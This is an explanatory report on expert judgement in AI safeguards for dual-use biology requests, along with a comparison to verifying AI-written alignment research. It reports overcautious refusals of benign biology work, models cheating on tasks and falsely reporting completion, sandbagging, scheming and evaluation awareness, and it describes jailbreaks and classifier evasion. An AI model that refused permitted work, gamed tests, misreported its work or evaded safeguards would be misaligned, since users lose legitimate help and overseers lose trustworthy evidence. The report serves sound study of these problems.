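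Curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, was a tougher test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one project and unusually clean, so this result is weak evidence of what the model would find in neglected software.

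Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both improvements come partly from its skill at building exploits, since a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and similar disagreements continue. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats its general-purpose model, Astra, on most cybersecurity tasks, but the security lab Irregular found that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger only on long, multistep tasks and that the two were otherwise broadly comparable.

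Researchers could settle much of the argument about Mythos Preview without attacking a real system. They could give it and an older model the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one finds. The result wouldn't show how much criminals would gain from the model, because that also depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable software fix it.

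## How is scarce expert judgement applied to millions of requests, and how well does it work?

The doctoral candidates who rated chatbot answers for Li and colleagues spent about an hour and a half on each answer. No AI company can give that much attention to every request, so companies use experts mostly at the start of the process. Experts help write rules about what to restrict, along with a modest number of examples. Language models use these to generate a much larger set of examples, which developers use to train a classifier or the assistant itself. Other models then grade the results, and experts check a sample.

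This makes a little expert judgement go a long way, but it does the same for experts' mistakes.

### Deciding what to restrict

The biosecurity group SecureBio has published an unusually clear account of the experts' part in this process. Its benchmark, *BioTIER*, tests finished models rather than training them, but SecureBio had to make the same decisions to build it that a company makes about which biology to restrict. SecureBio sorted the benchmark's prompts into three tiers.

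| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The few most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | Nobody, except people testing safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering methods | Verified researchers |
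| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with doctorates in fields such as virology and biosecurity wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. The experts varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so that a model couldn't do well just by spotting alarming words. They also devoted 10 of the 24 themes in the harmless tier to subjects close to the boundary, such as biosafety, because a crude filter is most likely to make mistakes there.

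### From rules to a classifier

A few hundred prompts are enough to test a model but far too few to train a good classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic generates more. The company starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to permit and restrict. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal.

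The next steps are mostly automatic:

1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Models translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, partly by using known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards).
3. A model invents new attacks. Training on all the successful attacks made the classifier refuse too much, so the researchers kept only those that drew out a real answer. They added about as many innocent questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.
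4. Developers train one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers.

The rules determine the labels, so experts don't have to read each example. But if the experts forget a topic, the models will probably generate few examples of it, and if a rule is so broad that it labels a harmless activity as dangerous, the classifier will learn that mistake from a great many examples.

After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

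Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by first deciding how many harmless conversations they were willing to block. For example, they allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate on one set of longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within such limits. Biosecurity experts can help measure how many attacks get through at each threshold, but it is a value judgement how many honest users a company should turn away to stop one more attack.

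### Strong defences and usable ones

Anthropic's first version was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. Nobody found one in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours.

Later versions added far fewer refusals. One that covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic, and one for chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In automated tests, the chemical version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. However, Anthropic's paid attackers had worked on the first version, so the best evidence that the classifiers resist attack comes from a different system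 than the best evidence that they are usable.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) largely closed that gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers could evade the older system by asking the model to write in a code that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the request, so their new classifier reads the request and the answer together. They also reduced computation by screening every exchange with a lightweight classifier and passing only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier.

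The final version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that answered all eight test questions in detail. Expert attackers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. If 1% of all requests concerned biology and every flag fell on those, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system flagged 5% of biology requests. Sharma and colleagues found a similar concentration in chemistry, where the classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 ordinary conversations beyond those the model itself refused, about nine times the increase they caused in general traffic.

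### Safe completions

A developer can train the assistant itself to decide how much to say instead of relying on a separate filter. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, using a reward scheme that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Yuan and colleagues call the method safe-completion training because it is based on the safety of the answer rather than a guess about the intent behind the request.

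The model learns to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully. For sensitive ones, it gives a general answer without working details, called a "safe completion". If even that would be unsafe, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative. Useful alternatives also raise the helpfulness score, so a refusal can earn some reward.

Suppose somebody asks for a detailed procedure with a dangerous use. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, and a curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Both earn a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so training favours it over the other two.

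Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk. A model judge rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of those from the older o3. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. A fairer comparison used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. They were about equally safe on these prompts, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. The method's clearest benefit in biology is therefore more help for users without a measurable loss of safety.

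OpenAI also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers preferred the safe-completion models, but OpenAI had recruited them for their record on general office work and did not show them its safety policy. Reviewers like these can probably judge advice about stealing cars, but they are much less able to tell whether an overview of a virology method has left out the detail that could enable harm.

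### Models as graders, experts as auditors

Developers and outside researchers mostly use language models to grade answers, and this works best when the question is narrow. For BioTIER, three models vote on whether an answer contains the substance the user asked for, and all three agree about 96% of the time. Experts decided which requests were dangerous when they wrote the prompts, so the models don't have to judge whether an answer is correct or dangerous.

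Weidener and colleagues used a similar panel for RefusalBench. Three model judges labelled 12,684 answers, and all three gave different labels on 257 of them. A domain expert then reviewed a tenth of those, or about 26 answers. In nearly all 257 cases, the judges agreed that the model had refused and disagreed only about the kind of refusal, which makes the small size of the review less worrying. But because the expert reviewed only answers on which the judges disagreed, the review couldn't find mistakes that all three judges shared.

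Model judges are less reliable at judging how useful an answer would be to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues graded jailbreaks by checking how many points from an unrestricted model's answer also appeared in the answer the attacker obtained. Some of the most successful participants exploited this by eliciting very long answers, which matched more points without giving much real help. The grader also had trouble distinguishing harmless background knowledge from actionable information, which is the distinction that matters most for dual-use requests. In *FUSE*, a model judge scored answers as considerably more dangerous than experts did.

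Experts can have a much larger effect by correcting the rules. For the August 2026 update to Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training data and retrained the classifier. The experts' comments helped change how the classifier handled a very large number of requests that no expert would read.

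Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A weaker model answers the blocked requests, so a user whose harmless request is blocked usually still gets an answer, but a worse one.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when almost nobody is asking for anything harmful. Suppose a company receives 10 million biology requests and 100 of them are harmful. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ones and the companies may not know either. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

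- True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

Only about one flagged request in 527 is harmful. If an expert spent ten minutes on each flagged request, the review would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. These estimates depend heavily on the false alarm rate.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Harmful share of flagged requests | Expert review |
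|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1 in 54 | 850 hours |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1 in 527 | 8,300 hours |
| 3.4% | 340,000 | 1 in 3,580 | 57,000 hours |

The top and bottom rows use the rates Anthropic reported for general traffic and for ordinary chemistry conversations. The chemistry rate is probably a better guide to what biologists experience, although it comes from an older classifier.

Expert review wouldn't fix the problem completely, even if a company could afford it. If experts made the wrong decision on 5% of flagged requests, then in the 0.5% case they would correctly confirm about 90 harmful requests but also uphold the block on about 2,500 harmless ones. A 5% error rate is optimistic, given how much experts disagree about difficult cases.

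Finding what the classifier missed is even harder. In this example, five harmful requests are among the nearly 10 million that it let through. An expert who checked 10,000 of these at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it.

Companies therefore measure what share of attacks their classifiers catch using attacks they generate themselves or pay people to attempt. This shows how well a classifier handles attackers who behave like the testers. A trained scientist who asks for help with plausible research doesn't need a jailbreak, and their requests would not resemble most of these attacks.

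### What outside tests have found

SecureBio ran BioTIER ten times on each of 52 models. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the hazardous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary with hazardous ones, so its refusal rate on this test overstates how often it would refuse an ordinary biology question.

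Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one hazardous theme, which SecureBio doesn't name for safety reasons. That theme also accounted for over 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. SecureBio doesn't explain why, but we'd expect this pattern if several companies had left the same topic out of their rules.

Differences between companies' safeguards also limit what any one company can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download and run, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strictest safeguards offer little practical security if people can get a capable model that answers freely. But the benchmark doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a model that answers 95% of hazardous prompts isn't necessarily much help to an attacker.

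RefusalBench uses Youden's J to measure how well a model's refusals track risk. J is the share of dual-use prompts the model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. The table gives the results for six of the 19 models.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
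| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6. It could not do better than Opus 4.6 on dual-use prompts, which the older model already refused every time. However, a high J shows only that a model follows RefusalBench's fixed rule, and some prompts the rule counts as dual-use are legitimate research.

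The two benchmarks also gave opposite results for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. It refused nearly everything on RefusalBench, including 91.5% of the benign prompts, but fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts on BioTIER. Differences between the benchmarks' prompts may explain some of this. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, may also have contributed. When Weidener and colleagues tried other system prompts on five models, refusal rates varied by up to 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. They didn't test Kimi this way, but a range this wide means that a refusal rate measured under one system prompt is a poor guide to how a model will behave in software that uses another.

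### Refusal rates that change after release

The same model can also behave differently from one month to the next. In July 2026, SecureBio retested four models it had first tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts, GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer, and Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. Most of Gemini's change seems to have come from a new filter around the model, and Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

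SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts have fallen from 88.5% to about 80% since early October. The companies' filters accounted for both changes.

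The Opus 5.5 result suggests that many of its earlier refusals added almost no protection, at least against direct questions like BioTIER's. Anthropic might reply that refusing more broadly helps against disguised requests, which BioTIER doesn't test. Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 refused more than 40% of the prompts that SecureBio's experts thought everyone should be able to ask. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on harmless prompts in the original study, had refused less than a quarter.

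In September, the biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a soap-like substance that laboratories use to break open human cells in patient samples, which makes microbial DNA easier to find. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered. Quick, a specialist in the subject, gave Opus 5's answer 75% and gave 85% to two answers from the downloadable models, including one that cost five cents.

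This was one question with one judge, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is best at biology. The refusal is more informative, because it led two legitimate researchers to use models with fewer safeguards. Constantinides also complained that Claude's filters were erratic. In the same week, Opus had refused a basic question about DNA structure and freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses. A filter that changes without notice is much harder for researchers to plan around than a strict rule.

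OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can also cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Checking the user instead

Even a better classifier can't establish who a user is or why they are asking. Under Wybitul's proposal, models would refuse grey-zone requests unless the user had the right credentials, and domain experts would help decide what proof users must give for each category of knowledge. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for a common gene-editing technique require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.

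Identity checks are cheap, at less than $2 per user by Wybitul's estimate. They also leave a record that investigators can use later, which may deter some people.

Wybitul's argument for verifying users is strongest for requests that models already refuse. A company can answer these requests for verified users and keep refusing everyone else, so legitimate users can gain access and nobody loses it. This need not reduce safety, provided the checks keep out nearly all the people who mean harm. Verification is harder to justify for requests that models now answer, because honest users would have to do extra work. But Wybitul estimates that even a badly designed system that demanded credentials for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

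BioTIER's tiers lead to much the same policy, with the middle tier open to verified researchers. But SecureBio warns that people may share or fake credentials, and that confirming someone's identity is easier than confirming their intent. Anthropic's threat report describes a relay that resold access to Claude, which shows that sharing is a real problem.

Companies have already adopted versions of this idea. In April 2026 OpenAI released its biology model GPT-Rosalind only to selected business customers that do legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In September OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

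OpenAI has a separate scheme for its general-purpose models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and describe a purpose that fits their institution's mission. The terms also call for channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models to biologists. Its *Expanding support for scientists* says the company was working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

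With trusted access, a company largely judges the user instead of the output. It may not be able to tell whether an answer about a virus would help someone build a weapon, but it can check that a university exists, that the applicant works there, and that the project fits what the university does. Institutions can also watch what happens in their laboratories, which an AI company can't. The weakness is that these checks mostly establish that someone is a real scientist, and the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report seemed to be one.

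Relying on credentials may also leave a company knowing less about its own rules. If it answers vetted users and refuses everyone else, it learns who qualified but seldom whether the answer was dangerous.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is uncomfortable with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight", according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*. His objection applies to the classifiers too, because Anthropic decided how many harmless conversations they could block and how wide to make Fable 5's safety margin. OpenAI decides which organisations are eligible for its programme and can suspend them at its sole discretion.

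Knowing more biology wouldn't settle these value judgements. Anthropic's work with the US government involves a public authority, but only one country's, and scientists elsewhere will depend on the result. Wybitul worries that requiring certificates that don't exist in every country could exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests that companies work with regional authorities and approve some people manually.

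Vetting users also doesn't remove the need to judge outputs. OpenAI's special access programme allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything associated with making weapons. The people most likely to ask questions close to weapons work are trained scientists with good credentials, so the system has to distinguish legitimate research from weapons work in the cases experts find hardest.

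## In what ways does this resemble checking outputs no one can check?

A company that can't decide whether a virologist's question is too dangerous to answer can ask other virologists, refuse, or find out more about the person asking. These options may not be available for the task that worries Bowkis and colleagues. In the plan they criticise, each generation of AI research agents helps to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, and the developer releases the new system if the estimate is low enough.

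Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tried to undermine it. The research could look convincing, survive extensive human review, and still be wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the agents might sabotage the work or that nobody might find a way to align the next system.

### Why reviewers might miss the errors

The plan depends on two judgements that are very hard to check. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models. Someone must first judge what those results imply about the real system, and then combine many uncertain results into a single estimate. Human researchers make mistakes at both steps too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think mistakes in AI-written research will be harder to find.

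One reason is that developers train agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. If training removed exactly the errors they caught, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors would remain. Equally skilled reviewers would then catch about 9 of each. The number of errors caught would have fallen by 82%, from 100 to 18, while the true number would have fallen by only half, from 200 to 100.

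*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research proposals, offers some evidence that presentation can be stronger than substance. In a blinded review, experts compared AI proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts noticed the weakness, so this isn't an example of an undetected error, but a hurried reviewer might have been more impressed.

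Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. The mistake is easy to fix once someone sees it, but models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, so an agent's work could reveal a test in ways that no reviewer would check.

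Errors in AI-written research are also likely to be correlated, because agents share training data and often the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Suppose ten papers each report evidence against scheming, and each result is twice as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent will double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1 against scheming, or about a 0.1% probability of scheming.

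But suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, the results mean nothing and the probability of scheming is still 50%. The overall probability is therefore about 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%, roughly fifty times higher than the first estimate. Another paper based on the same assumption would hardly change it.

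The volume of AI-written research makes this worse, because reviewers will have less time for each paper and connections between papers will be harder to trace. Finally, the solution to alignment may depend on concepts that humans can't follow. This last reason is speculative, but the other four could apply to agents much like today's. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

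Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains a present-day assessment of this kind. Anthropic concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It gives four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Taken alone, each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

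The stronger conclusion can be reasonable only if the four arguments are at least partly independent. One of the limitations Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could make more than one of the arguments fail at once. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but this is less reassuring if Claude has the same blind spots as the work it reviewed.

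### When trial and error is too dangerous

Later experiments correct many of science's mistakes, but do so less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment, the correction might come only after a dangerous release.

Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and contrasts them with training an AI to make money. A developer could reward the AI for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and then for raising a company's value by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but even at the last step a reckless company could probably fail several times and learn from it.

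The equivalent last step in alignment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and learn from the catastrophe. A much safer step is to reward research that looks good to human reviewers, but this kind of training leaves subtle errors behind. Griffin considers it an open question whether there is a useful step between these two. If there isn't, research that makes AI more capable could be automated much faster than research that makes it safe.

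Overseers do get some feedback, because small failures can correct an assessment that was too optimistic. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This is encouraging if serious misalignment produces small, visible failures first, but a system hiding its aims would try to avoid them.

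### What experiments and proofs can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, and explains why by sorting research according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a measurement improved. An alignment example is reducing how often a model cheats.
- In "normal science", people test ideas against experiments or check the mathematics. They still have to interpret the results, but fields such as physics and biology have a good record of doing so.
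- In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor proofs help much, and people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical examples, and experts in these areas have found it much harder to reach agreement.

Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science on this definition because physicists could test its predictions. The definition depends on how people can check a result, regardless of how much thought went into it.

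Carlsmith thinks AI could do a huge amount of experimental alignment research, some of which could improve how people evaluate conceptual alignment research. He also points out that the AI needs only to match top human researchers at first, and work at that level should be easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. People in other sciences will also need to evaluate research done by AI, so there will be commercial pressure to get better at it.

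Bowkis and colleagues would reply that experimental work contains many small judgement calls. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to choose what to look for, how to set up the situation, and what counts as a failure. People can rerun the experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. How serious this is depends on how much of the final safety assessment rests on such choices. Much of Anthropic's August assessment seems to rest on them.

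Judging a dual-use request also involves questions from different categories in Carlsmith's scheme. Experts can use normal science to check whether a laboratory protocol works, but whether answering questions about it is worth the risk depends partly on how many people will want to misuse the answer over the coming years, which no experiment can settle.

### Comparing the two tasks

| | Dual-use request | AI-written safety argument |
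|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the knowledge? | Most reviewers, but not specialists | Possibly everyone |
| What is the standard? | Whether the answer gives too much real help | Whether the risk is low enough |
| Where is the severe risk? | Spread over millions of decisions | Concentrated in a few releases |
| What can people test safely? | Harmless versions of the task | Weaker models |
| Who might be deceiving the reviewer? | The user | The author of the argument |
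| What happens if reviewers can't decide? | The company can refuse | The developer can hold back the system |
| What can people check besides the output? | The user's identity and employer | The AI's training, behaviour and internal workings |

The tasks are alike in the first four rows, though less so than the shared descriptions suggest. In both, reviewers use a vague standard to guard against rare, severe harm. But a company makes so many decisions about dual-use requests that it can adjust its threshold, compare refusal rates, and fix a classifier that performs badly. A single wrong answer also seldom leads to disaster. A developer, however, releases a frontier model only a few times a year, and one bad decision might lead to disaster.

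Safe stand-ins may also be more informative in biology than in AI oversight. A harmless virus can require much the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one, so a trial that uses it can still measure most of what it needs to. A weaker AI is safer to study because it is less capable, but greater capability may be what makes a system start to scheme, or makes its scheming hard to detect. An experiment on the weaker system could therefore miss what researchers most need to know about.

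Companies can also test many of their misuse safeguards directly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that involved evading DNA order screening. With OpenAI's outer biology filters off, an early version of the model refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters. Griffin hopes to find this sort of safe correction for alignment.

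### How much do the differences matter?

Checking an output is much harder when the possible adversary is its author rather than the user. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch innocent mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. A virologist who reviews a chatbot's answer is usually in the easier position, because the possible adversary is the user.

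The comparison still has some use, because the argument about undetected errors concerns agents that aren't scheming. Persistent users can also create a similar problem. If people who mean harm reword their requests until one gets through, the successful requests will be those the safeguards are worst at recognising, just as training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers are worst at spotting. But the company can ban a user who does this, whereas in training the developer itself creates the pressure towards undetected errors, over far more examples than any user could try.

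The option to refuse weakens the comparison more. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards diverted queries to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so refusals caused little trouble for most users. They caused more for biologists, and Anthropic later loosened the biology block to reduce false positives, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

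A developer can also reject a safety argument it doesn't understand. That leaves it without a solution, but it knows it lacks one. However, holding back its AI system denies it to every user at once, and a competitor may release a similar one. If the best safety arguments eventually become too strange for people to follow, a developer that always rejects such arguments will never benefit from them. Reviewers of dual-use requests can get by with refusing whenever they are in doubt, so the work may give them little practice at deciding when something they don't fully understand is safe enough to accept.

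That leaves checks on the user, such as trusted access. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem clever enough to invent it. The same story would be much weaker evidence if Bob were a superintelligence. Trusted access also relies on knowledge about the person. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with Mythos reserved for organisations that have applied for access.

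People can gather similar evidence about an AI by studying how it behaves in tests, but the AI may notice the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment.

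In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an investigation of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Scientists may also behave better than usual when applying for access, but their publication records don't change because somebody looks at them.

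In principle, though, people could eventually learn more about an AI than about a human user. Carlsmith notes that tools good enough to reveal what an AI was trying to do would give people strong reason to trust its work, even if they couldn't evaluate it directly. No one can inspect a virologist's motives this way. Until such tools exist, credentials give people judging dual-use requests a real but limited advantage, since confirming that an institution is genuine often leaves the purpose of the research unclear.

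### When models outscore the experts

The remaining difference is that there are still experts who understand dual-use requests, though this is becoming less true in virology. The full Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Experts score 21.6% on the full test, according to SecureBio. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with its biology filters off, and did about equally well on a revised version that is harder to solve by shortcuts. Both of the model's scores exclude questions it refused to answer.

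Suppose an expert and the model each answer a question, and their mistakes are independent. The model alone is right on 0.61 × 0.784 ≈ 48% of questions, and the expert alone is right on 0.216 × 0.39 ≈ 8%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model nearly six times out of seven. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

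Real reviewers are better placed than this suggests, because they can look things up, ask colleagues, and examine the model's reasoning. But they can't judge how much the advice would help someone until they know whether it would work, and on questions like these, even experts may no longer know.

Companies face a harder version of this problem when they assess whether a model could help develop new weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

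Trials with novices can provide evidence about CB-1, at least for harmless versions of the work. CB-2 is much harder to test. Few people have the expertise that a model would have to replace, so hardly anyone can serve as a comparison or grade its work. Nobody has verified answers for a weapon that doesn't exist, and building the weapon to get them would be indefensible. Anthropic said it held its judgement "with some uncertainty", and released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

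This decision is about misuse, but it has most of the features that make an alignment assessment hard. It also depends partly on alignment, because a model that deliberately did badly on biology tests (known as sandbagging) would appear further from the threshold than it was.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic updated its definition in August 2026. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

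### Do alignment researchers agree with one another?

Alignment still has experts too, but they may agree with each other even less than biosecurity experts do. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

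Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, researchers from the other pair had the same preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't help in general, since agreement across all judgements was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when researchers reported strong confidence after the discussion, which they did in less than a fifth of the comparisons.

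To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. If we correct for chance as kappa does, 77% becomes 0.54 and the original 53% becomes 0.06. The three evaluators who sorted virus papers for Godbold and colleagues reached about 0.57, though they applied an official definition and two of them had seen the third's opinion.

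The low starting figure may exaggerate how divided the field is. One model wrote all the proposals by the same method, so many may have been about equally good. More senior researchers might also have agreed more. But these were proposals for experiments, which Carlsmith expects to be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, so researchers could disagree more about an argument that no experiment can test.

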